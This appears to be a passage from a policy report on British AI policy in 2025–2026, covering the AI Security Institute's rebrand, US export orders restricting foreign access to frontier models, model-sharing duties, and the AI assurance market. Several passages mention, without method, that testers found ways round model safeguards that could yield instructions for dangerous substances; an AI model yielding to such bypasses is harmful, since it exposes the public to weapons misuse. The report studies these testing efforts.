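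Businesses invested £11.2 billion in digital infrastructure in 2025, 4% less than in 2024, according to Office for National Statistics figures reported in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026). The £68 billion of pledges is about six times that amount. The official total includes broadband and mobile networks, so a fall in network building could hide a rise in data centre investment. The 2025 total was still the third-highest since 1997, but spending did not surge overall in the first year of the growth plan.

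British AI companies raised more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024, and Nscale accounted for a large part of it. Nscale then raised another $2 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $14.6 billion. It supplies the kind of computing that Clifford's plan called for, so government support may well have helped it. Narayan considers a British computing company a source of "strategic leverage", though Nscale will provide less leverage until its largest British site gets electricity.

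Electricity remains the main difficulty. In June 2026 techUK's *The Industrial Strategy* found that most of the government's technology programme was on course, except for power costs, slow grid connections and the delayed decision on copyright. The United States already has about 22 times Britain's data centre capacity, according to techUK's *Data Centres*, and will probably add 76 gigawatts by 2030 while Britain adds 3. On those figures, the ratio would rise slightly, to about 24.

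### Competing verdicts

Supporters of the government's approach thought it was sensibly focused. Kyle argued that Britain could not take advantage of AI without dealing with its gravest risks, which is a reason to keep testing models while pursuing growth. In *Me, myself and AI*, written for the Social Market Foundation shortly before the renaming, Robinson hoped that Britain could find a "third way" between Europe and America and attract companies that thought European rules too strict but wanted more certainty than America offered. Britain has been less strict than the EU, but it has not settled its rules on frontier models or copyright, so it does not yet offer the certainty Robinson had in mind.

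The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants wider use of AI, thought the government had changed too little. Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* called for an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. She argued that the new name achieved little because the institute had always studied extreme risks, and that it drew attention to the institute's "limited relevance". Her first point agrees with Hogarth's account, but AISI's early access to Mythos seems to weaken the second. An institute for adoption might have made British businesses more productive, but Anthropic would probably have had little reason to show it an unreleased model.

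The move towards security worried the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She feared that superficial checks might give unreliable systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted testers kept apart from industry partnerships. Her concern about these partnerships has some basis, because the government announced AISI's new name together with an agreement to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. But AISI has found gaps in the safeguards of every leading model, which suggests that its checks have not been superficial so far.

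Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, told The Independent that dropping ethical questions would undermine Britain's ability to lead the global conversation. Many governments care more about discrimination and false information than about engineered viruses, and Britain may now have less to offer them.

In September 2024, *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, warned that Britain was stepping back from "a hard-won position of international influence". Labour had by then cancelled £1.3 billion of AI projects, dismissed an adviser who had co-founded AISI and scaled back plans for AISI's San Francisco office. Most of the cancelled money was for computing, so the cuts hurt Britain's commercial prospects at least as much as its safety work. The government has since promised a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, and AISI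 has kept growing. The warning fits British diplomacy better than funding, since Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration a little over a year after persuading other governments to sign the one at Bletchley.

### An imperfect trial

Britain changed its language, its diplomacy and the edges of AISI's remit, but kept the institute's staff, most of its research and roughly the same budget. A fair test of the critics' advice would have cut safety work and changed little else, so critics can say that Britain never really followed it. They would find it harder to explain why companies kept naming electricity and copyright as their obstacles when they could still have complained about the institute.

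American policy changed at the same time. Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and his administration then pressed other countries to build and buy American technology. Any British government would have had to respond, whatever it thought of the Lords committee's argument. This pressure also makes it hard to tell whether Microsoft and the others were reacting to British policy, Washington's encouragement or rising demand for AI.

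It is also too early to see the full effect. A data centre announced in September 2025 could easily take until 2028 to open, even with a grid connection. Meanwhile the government's priorities have moved back towards safety, as AISI's extra money in the 2026 Budget suggests.

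## Dependence on American companies for access to models

None of the changes in 2025 gave Britain a frontier model of its own. It still depends on American companies because it can't test or use the best models without their consent and has no equally good substitute. AISI needs to examine these models before they go on sale, and British banks and cyber defenders need to use them afterwards. In 2026 the American government interfered with both kinds of access.

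### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can turn other countries' dependence into power. Businesses tend to join whichever network already has the most members, so over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Banks, for example, arrange international payments through a single messaging service, SWIFT. A state with authority over a hub can watch what others send through it (the paper's "panopticon effect") or cut them off (its "chokepoint effect").

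To use a network hub to gather information or cut other countries off, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies had both for financial messaging, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the US government could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off. In an earlier age of globalisation, Britain was itself a hub for trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

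American companies control the servers that run the best American models, so foreigners use the models remotely and the US government has authority over the supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares this chokepoint to China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz.

The theory doesn't fit perfectly. SWIFT is valuable to a bank because other banks use it, but a frontier model would be just as useful to a British bank if nobody else had it. In that respect Britain's position is closer to what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence, in which a country relies on another for a product with no substitute supplier. One good alternative supplier would end this dependence. Leaving a network is harder because a country has to persuade many others to leave with it.

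Britain still depends on foreign companies even when it hosts the data centres. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and manage it with their own software. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, told MPs that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

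### The June export order

The table lists the main events of 2026 and the evidence for each.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Britain says AISI has tested Anthropic's first Mythos model | Government letter |
| 12 June | Washington bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement, which a US official confirmed |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the order | Anthropic and the commerce secretary |
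| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement and a letter from AISI |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants new models kept from AISI until US review | Two anonymous sources, then an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports a reversal | Newspaper report without public confirmation from Washington |
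| 12 October | Narayan says AISI is testing the latest models | Ministerial speech |

AISI's early access helped the government in April. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, ministers could use British test results to tell companies, in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), that Mythos was substantially better at hacking than earlier models.

In the second week of June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. A minister told the House of Lords in *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*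 that AISI had tested both versions before their release.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

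The US government thought users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

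One peer told the Lords that AISI had also found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, some of which might have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this. If the peer was right, British testers could only report the serious weaknesses they found, while the American government responded to a similar finding by taking the model off the market.

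This was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, but an essay published by Harvard Law Review expressed doubt that the department could treat potential access to a model as an export. If the essay is right, Washington does not meet one of the conditions in Farrell and Newman's theory, but Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court to decide.

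Allies lost access along with everyone else. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that some close allies were already using Mythos for cyber defence. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

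On 26 June Anthropic said it could again supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. The Commerce Department's letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also allowed those organisations' foreign employees to use the model. French citizens employed by these organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, although the French government could not.

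The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. Engadget cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic began discussing with the government which foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office answered that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier.

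The missing model soon became a political issue. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI threatened national security but could also help protect it, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. AISI's relations with Parliament were poor at the time. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) had complained to the institute in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request.

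Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the committee that month. In the letter, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 and said it was talking to Anthropic and other companies every day. This is the best official evidence that AISI did not have the model, but it describes a limit on all non-American organisations rather than a decision aimed at Britain, and gives no reason for that limit.

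A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

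The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also gave the explanation that "they're American companies". Letting defenders go first makes some sense, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them yet. It is less clear why a British government laboratory testing the model under a confidentiality agreement would put those defenders at risk.

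A British official anonymously confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Bloomberg's story in Business Standard. The British government said in its public statement that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and did not mention the request.

It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, but Anthropic has not explained its decision. The request became public more than three weeks after the model's release, and nobody has said publicly when the White House made it. The senior official also claimed that American policy had been to review every new frontier model first. That could be true even though AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, if American agencies had finished reviewing them sooner. In that case,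 Washington may have made AISI wait longer in September without changing its policy.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The restriction is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between two newspaper reports, but the request itself may have been in force for longer.

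The next day the AI minister gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to ANI, he also said the government had been working with Washington and the companies to "retain access". Those talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. "Retain" implies that Britain never lost access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss.

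The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The speech therefore confirmed that AISI had access to a leading model in October, but not that Anthropic had given it Mythos 5.1. Narayan had told Parliament in January that the government does not routinely say which models AISI tests, so outsiders would struggle to check. The government did name GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon when people doubted the institute's access.

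### Whether a stronger British industry would have helped

Critics of the safety emphasis can cite the loss of Mythos 5.1 as evidence that expertise without an industry is fragile, because expertise alone gives a country nothing to bargain with. The events of 2026 support the claim that such expertise is fragile, but the Lords committee's argument holds only if a stronger British industry could have prevented the loss.

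The Commerce Department would presumably have issued its June order even if Britain had had twice as many AI start-ups and data centres. The order shut out the EU, despite its huge market, and France, despite Mistral. It overruled Anthropic, whose commercial strength is far beyond anything Britain could build in a few years. For two weeks, even American companies lost access to the model.

No American ally has a frontier company on the American scale, so nobody has seen how Washington would treat one that did. If Washington restricted access, such an ally could withhold its own models or offer other countries a substitute. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that Washington's leverage over its allies will last only while American models remain far enough ahead to be worth depending on, and that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies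 to build their own or move closer to China. But only a model nearly as good as the American ones would weaken that leverage. The critics' argument therefore supports building a frontier model with other countries much more strongly than it supports shifting AISI's budget to British business.

Defenders of AISI can see the same events as a success, since Britain regained access after Washington restricted it. According to LBC, the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for this. AISI also has something to offer the companies because it has helped repair their safeguards.

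That reading relies heavily on one newspaper's account, which flatters the minister. American policy was also softening more generally. Rozen notes that two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The White House had reportedly asked only for a delay, so AISI might have received some of the models anyway after the American reviews. In June, access returned after Anthropic made promises about security, without any visible contribution from AISI.

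A third possibility is that no plausible British industry or institute would have changed what Washington regarded as a security decision. This explanation fits the June order best, because the order exempted no ally, however skilled or rich. It doesn't explain why AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test the first Mythos model in April. Expertise seems to influence which foreign government a developer approaches first, but only when Washington allows it to approach any.

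Another dispute would help distinguish between these explanations. If weak industry is the cause, allies with stronger AI companies or larger markets should lose less access than Britain and regain it sooner. If regaining access depends on expertise, AISI should get it back before other countries' testers. If neither matters much, allies should lose access at the same time and regain it together when the Americans finish their reviews. That is roughly what happened with Fable 5, which returned everywhere on the same day. The choice of foreign partners for restricted models such as Mythos 5.1 would be a better test, because Anthropic and the US government have to decide who gets access first.

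Some governments have tried to settle in advance which countries get access first. Chatham House reports that the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. AISI's record would help Britain's case for membership. But the American government, which can cut off Anthropic's customers at short notice, could also suspend such a scheme, as it suspended its technology deal with Britain in 2025.

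### A legal duty to share models

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has demanded a legal right of access. Parliament could meet this demand by requiring developers to give AISI a model before selling it in Britain. This duty would have applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists all three as launched on 22 September.

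A duty triggered by sale would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so such a duty could miss the ones AISI most needs to see.

The effect of a British law would also depend on what the US government had done. If the White House had only asked a company not to share a model with AISI, the company could reply that British law required it to. If the Commerce Department had prohibited sharing through an export order, the company could not obey both governments. It would almost certainly obey the American order and stop selling the model in Britain, where it has far fewer customers. British users would then lose the model, and AISI would still not have tested it.

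Even without a conflict of laws, British customers might have to wait longer for new models. In June, Trump asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release, according to Chatham House. If AISI also needed 30 days and could start only after the American tests ended, British customers would wait an extra 30 days. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's newest Mythos model for about 12 weeks, so a similar model would spend more than a third of its time as the newest before British customers could use it. Testing in both countries at once would avoid the delay, but the White House reportedly asked the companies not to do that.

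A legal duty to hand over models might also reduce developers' goodwill towards AISI. The institute currently works with developers on their safeguards, and a company required by law to hand over a model might do only that. This is a reason to write the law carefully, but a weaker reason to have no law, since AISI's existing goodwill with developers was not enough to get it Mythos 5.1.

### Testing open-weight models

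AISI does not need permission to test open-weight models. Once a developer has published one, AISI can download it, run it on its own computers and repeat the tests as often as it likes, and no foreign government can take the copy away. Testing open models has been part of the institute's job since 2025, and the government promised in a statement published by UK Parliament to share the research with allies. The work is also useful because criminals can download the same models. Narayan said in October that increasingly capable open models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

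To test open models, AISI would have to pay for the computing that developers normally supply when they host a model for testers. Testing would also start too late to prevent a release. If AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a closed model, the developer can fix it before release. Once an open model is released, thousands of people may have copies that nobody can recall, so AISI can only warn the public and help potential victims prepare. The strongest open models also come mostly from Chinese companies, over which Britain has less influence.

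Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills, so testing a new closed model gives Britain several months' notice of what anyone may soon be able to download. If AISI could test only open models, it would learn of a new hacking ability at about the same time as the people who wanted to misuse it.

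## How safety work can add to commercial strength

Supporters of the safety emphasis expect it to bring Britain money as well as information. They hope that British firms will sell testing, that cautious customers will start using AI, that foreign companies and researchers will come to London, and that businesses will lose less to attacks. Each hope depends on different causes, so some could come true without the others.

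### The AI assurance industry

AI assurance is the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for those who build, buy or insure them. The usual figures for Britain are about 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Cavanaugh and Singer write that this industry "has spun up around AISI". Cavanaugh and Camilleri link the jobs to both AISI and the Bletchley summit.

The figures come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), for which the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. It found 524 firms with 12,572 employees and a gross value added of £1.01 billion. (Gross value added is what a firm's output is worth after subtracting what the firm bought from others to produce it.) Most of the firms are not assurance specialists:

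| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and have in-house assurance | 33 |

The 84 specialist firms account for £360 million of the total. Most of them are small.

AISI can't take much credit for the 12,500 jobs. Imperial College London dates the Frontier Economics study to May 2024, six months after AISI opened, when the institute had only a few dozen technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give Apollo Research, the AI company Faculty and a think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as examples of the group around AISI. Faculty and Apollo were both founded before AISI, in 2014 and spring 2023. The study excluded non-profits, which include the think tank.

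AISI may have helped more since then. New testing firms can use its Inspect software for free and hire people who trained there. The number of specialist firms had already risen from 17 in an earlier government study to 84, though the later researchers were looking specifically for assurance firms and probably found some that the first study had missed.

AISI and the assurance firms also mostly do different work. The specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. A bank may want to know whether a lending tool treats applicants fairly, while AISI tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, 98% of those asked about risk assessments knew of them, but only 35% had heard of red-teaming, the work AISI is best known for.

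The government's projections are less solid than its estimate for 2024. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That gives £6.53 billion by 2035, which requires growth of about 18% a year. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the 2035 figure to £18.8 billion, which requires about 30% a year. The roadmap makes this conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption but shows no calculation. Its ministerial foreword gives the figure as "over" £18.8 billion, while the same minister's statement in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* gives it as "as much as" that sum.

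Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the projection as nearly £20 billion by 2030. This appears to be the roadmap's figure with the date moved five years earlier. Reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would take growth of more than 60% a year from 2024.

The projection is very large, even for 2035. British cyber security, a much older industry with many worried customers, employs 69,600 people and adds £9.1 billion a year to the economy, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). AI assurance would have to grow to twice that size in about a decade, which would make it more than 50% larger than the entire British AI sector was in 2024. This could happen if AI spreads through the whole economy, since every new use is something to test, but the figure is still only a projection.

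The commercial benefit depends heavily on who has to buy assurance. DSIT found that most customers want to protect their reputations, and cited research suggesting that British buyers increasingly look to foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. British firms can sell assurance to the customers those laws create. This is the most plausible way for Britain to gain from regulation as the Porter hypothesis predicts. A British law would create more customers, but the government has not passed one in the past two years.

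Customers also have trouble telling good assurance from bad. DSIT's roadmap says the quality of the assurance British firms sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could do harm. Technical standards are still developing. Testers complain that clients won't show them the data or models they need to examine, sometimes to protect commercial secrets.

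The government is responding with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to create an assurance profession, starting with a code of ethics. In the consortium, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on qualifications, and AISI works on measurement with the National Physical Laboratory, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for testers of critical infrastructure, which they acknowledge is beyond its present job. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met the requirements, and the government would have a list of British suppliers to hire.

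The assurance industry is tiny compared with the business of building models and data centres. AI Score, a London company that helps organisations monitor their use of AI, raised $5.4 million in September 2026, according to London Loves Business. Nscale, which builds data centres, raised £2.5 billion in 2025. But testing AI suits Britain better than training it does, because testing depends more on skilled people than on cheap electricity. DSIT found that Britain's assurance market was already larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

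Testing AI systems for foreign developers would be a good business for Britain. It would give the country bargaining power only if those developers needed British testers in particular, and at present they can hire others.

### Whether safeguards increase the use of AI

When DSIT renamed AISI in 2025, it promised that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Like Donelan's 2024 argument, this promise depends on safeguards increasing trust, trust increasing use, and use increasing productivity.

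In the Institute of Directors' *Major blockers to AI adoption in British business*, 49.9% of company directors chose a lack of trust in AI's outcomes as a barrier. Directors could choose as many barriers as they liked, and slightly more, 50.7%, chose limited expertise among managers and boards. Security risks were chosen by 40.3%, safety and ethical risks by 32.1%, and uncertainty about regulation by 23.0%.

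The survey's examples of distrust were concerns about explainability and reliability. A director who worries that a chatbot will misread a contract learns little from AISI's finding that the same chatbot resists requests for help making anthrax. The survey's example of safety and ethical risks was bias, which AISI stopped studying in 2025. AISI's work on cyberattacks is closer to what directors worry about, but the everyday faults that put them off are mostly for assurance firms and developers to address.

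Ordinary people may want something simpler than a test report. DSIT's researchers held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and kitemarks. The sample is too small to represent the country, but the finding is plausible, since few people read the safety tests for products such as kettles. AISI is honest in refusing to certify any model as safe, but this means the best-known British tester doesn't supply the kind of mark these people were looking for.

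The evidence that distrust keeps businesses from using AI is weaker than the directors' answers suggest. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. It found that 32% used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). This increase happened without any new law on frontier AI. A shortage of skills or know-how was a problem for 67% of the firms already using AI, and for 78% of the firms that planned to start.

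*AI Adoption Research*, the UK government's survey from the previous year, found that businesses without AI most often said they had no need for it or lacked the skills. Fewer businesses had ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most serious barrier. Better safeguards might therefore persuade a minority of firms to adopt AI, while most of the others need training or a use for it.

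People can also distrust a technology and use it anyway. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) argues that assurance would reduce mistrust, and cites an American survey in which 93% of people had concerns about driverless cars. Yet by 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week to passengers who had presumably heard the same worrying stories.

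Finance is a useful test of whether rules discourage AI use because it is closely regulated. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms, and 86% said they used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Heavy regulation clearly hasn't stopped these firms from using AI, but it may not have encouraged them either, since banks are large and rich and have plenty of data. In the government's survey, 61% of information and communication firms, which have fewer rules to follow, used AI.

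The financial survey supports the trust argument more strongly when it comes to what firms let AI do. Although 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% were using or planning to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. A bank that could check an agent's reliability might give it more of this work, which is probably where good assurance could add most to productivity. But banks may also be cautious because they know who will be blamed for a mistake.

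Comparisons between countries don't settle whether regulation affects AI use. Microsoft estimates that 43.7% of people in Britain use AI, against 33.0% in the lightly regulated United States, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*. France, where the EU AI Act applies, is ahead of both. But surveys of workers and firms show higher adoption in the United States than in Europe, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited by the Office for National Statistics.

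Before the Bletchley summit, the government commissioned a model of the effects of regulation. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023) compared two options, a central AI regulator and changes to existing sector rules, with a baseline. Both options were hypothetical, so the results depend on assumptions about how customers would react. An empirical test would follow similar firms before and after a rule took effect for only some of them.

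Microsoft also surveyed 5,000 British employees and 1,000 business leaders. More than a third of each group wanted more regulation and safeguards. Among the employees, 35% thought AI had made their own jobs less secure, and 57% thought it harmed young people's job prospects. Testing models for dangerous abilities won't reassure people who mainly fear that AI will be good enough to replace them.

Evidence that AI makes businesses more productive is fairly encouraging. Half of the adopters in the government's 2026 survey reported a generally modest overall gain in productivity, and 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. In the 2025 survey, 75% of users reported better workforce productivity, but 77% saw no measurable rise in revenue, according to Technopolis Group. These figures are managers' own judgements, and few managers will have measured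 how the same work would have gone without AI.

In November 2026, the British Chambers of Commerce published modelling in which AI makes the economy between 2% and 10% larger by the end of 2031 than it would otherwise be. The higher figure is based on an assumed 57% productivity gain on 12% of work tasks, and the lower one on a 35% gain on 4% of tasks. Multiplying these gives about 7% and 1.4%, so the rest must come from other effects in the model, such as extra investment. Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses, researched both scenarios.

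The accountancy firm EY expects the UK economy to be nearly £50 billion larger by 2030 if AI investment continues, according to LBC's *AI could deliver £50bn boost to UK economy by 2030, report suggests*. EY also attributes much of Britain's better-than-expected growth in 2026 to industries that are adopting AI quickly.

If these forecasts are even partly right, wider use of AI matters far more to British living standards than the whole assurance industry does. But wider use would not necessarily give Britain more bargaining power. The three largest model suppliers account for 54% of financial firms' reported relationships with model suppliers, and only a minority of the firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider.

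### Foreign companies and researchers in London

Defenders of AISI can point to the planned expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic in London, since both companies work closely with the institute. Computer Weekly reports that their British workforces had already grown by some of the largest percentages in the industry since 2023. But both companies started with very few people there. Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most jobs and revenue, and all four had large British operations before AISI existed.

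The government has signed agreements with several AI companies. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced alongside AISI's new name in February 2025, was made through the Sovereign AI unit, a government team set up to build Britain's own strength in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would explore how its assistant Claude could help government agencies and would keep working with AISI on evaluations. OpenAI signed a similar memorandum that July and promised to share technical information with AISI.

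These agreements show that a company can test its models with the government and sell to it in the same period, but not that the testing brought the company to Britain. In June 2023, five months before AISI opened, OpenAI chose London for its first office outside America and praised the city's talent.

Much of that talent gathered around DeepMind. AISI also recruited there, so it benefited from the same pool that attracts the companies. Cavanaugh and Singer similarly attribute Isomorphic Labs' drug research in Britain to the country's strength in AI models for science. Tax seems a weaker attraction. Britain raised its main rate of corporation tax to 25% in 2023, while Ireland, another English-speaking country with many American technology offices, charges large multinationals 15%.

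AISI's most convincing contribution is to keep researchers in Britain who would otherwise have moved to San Francisco to study the dangers of frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it attracts top technical people even though it pays less than private companies. Some of these people will later start or join companies. How many would have left without AISI is unknown, and finding out would take a survey of its recruits.

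Staff at an American company's London office pay tax and rent in Britain, but the company's owners decide elsewhere what to build and whom to sell it to. Computer Weekly's figures suggest that the distinction between American and British companies matters. Revenue at firms dedicated to AI grew by 9% in 2024, compared with 68% for the whole sector, and American technology giants were responsible for much of the sector's growth.

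Agreements with foreign developers could hurt British firms if they help those developers win public contracts. Tim Flagg, the head of UKAI, asks in City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI* whether Britain is "importing capability by default and weakening our own market". Participants at a parliamentary meeting he attended thought public purchasing already favoured large foreign suppliers. AISI doesn't award public contracts, but its good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI probably make it easier for both companies to be heard in government.

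Foreign companies' offices in Britain can give rise to new firms, as Ineffable Intelligence's origins in DeepMind show. But foreign companies also keep buying successful British firms, and safety expertise does not prevent this. Accenture, a multinational consultancy based in Dublin, agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty, one of the firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite as evidence of Britain's strength in assurance.

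### What early warning is worth

Safety work can also save money by preventing damage. The Social Market Foundation says good risk management reduces losses from damaged assets, interrupted services, higher insurance costs, mistrust and lawsuits. Cavanaugh and Singer point out that AISI's early access to Mythos served this purpose.

The government has an economic reason to pay for AI assurance. Frontier Economics names "positive externalities", benefits that go to people who didn't pay for them, as one cause of the shortage of assurance. If a bank pays for a thorough test of a model and the developer fixes what it finds, every other bank using that model is safer for free. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The problem is worse when many firms rely on the same few models, as British financial firms do, because a single flaw can affect all of them.

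AISI would have to prevent relatively little damage to cover its cost. A cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for over a month in 2025 and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. With its extra funding, AISI will cost about £90 million a year, so by a rough calculation it would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 21 years. The attackers don't seem to have needed a frontier model, and AISI might not have stopped them. But if frontier models make such attacks more common, AISI would only have to reduce the damage slightly to be worth its budget.

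It is much harder to show that AISI has prevented any particular loss. If a developer fixes a weakness before release, there is no damage to measure. The government's letter to businesses about Mythos in April 2026 could only advise them to improve their defences. Its benefit depends on how many did so and whether they would have acted anyway after reading the news.

Preventing losses also does not necessarily help Britain gain on its competitors. When AISI finds a flaw and Anthropic fixes it, customers in Germany and America get the safer model too, without paying for AISI. Information that AISI passes only to the British government is more of a national advantage. A power company that learns a week early which attacks to expect can use that time to prepare, but even a short interruption of access, such as the one in the autumn of 2026, could wipe out that lead.

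### Testers who need goodwill

All these benefits depend on testers reporting honestly. A tester that relies on companies' cooperation has a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage products they rated, and gave top ratings to many products that later failed. A private assurance firm has the same problem if its client can switch to a more lenient firm.

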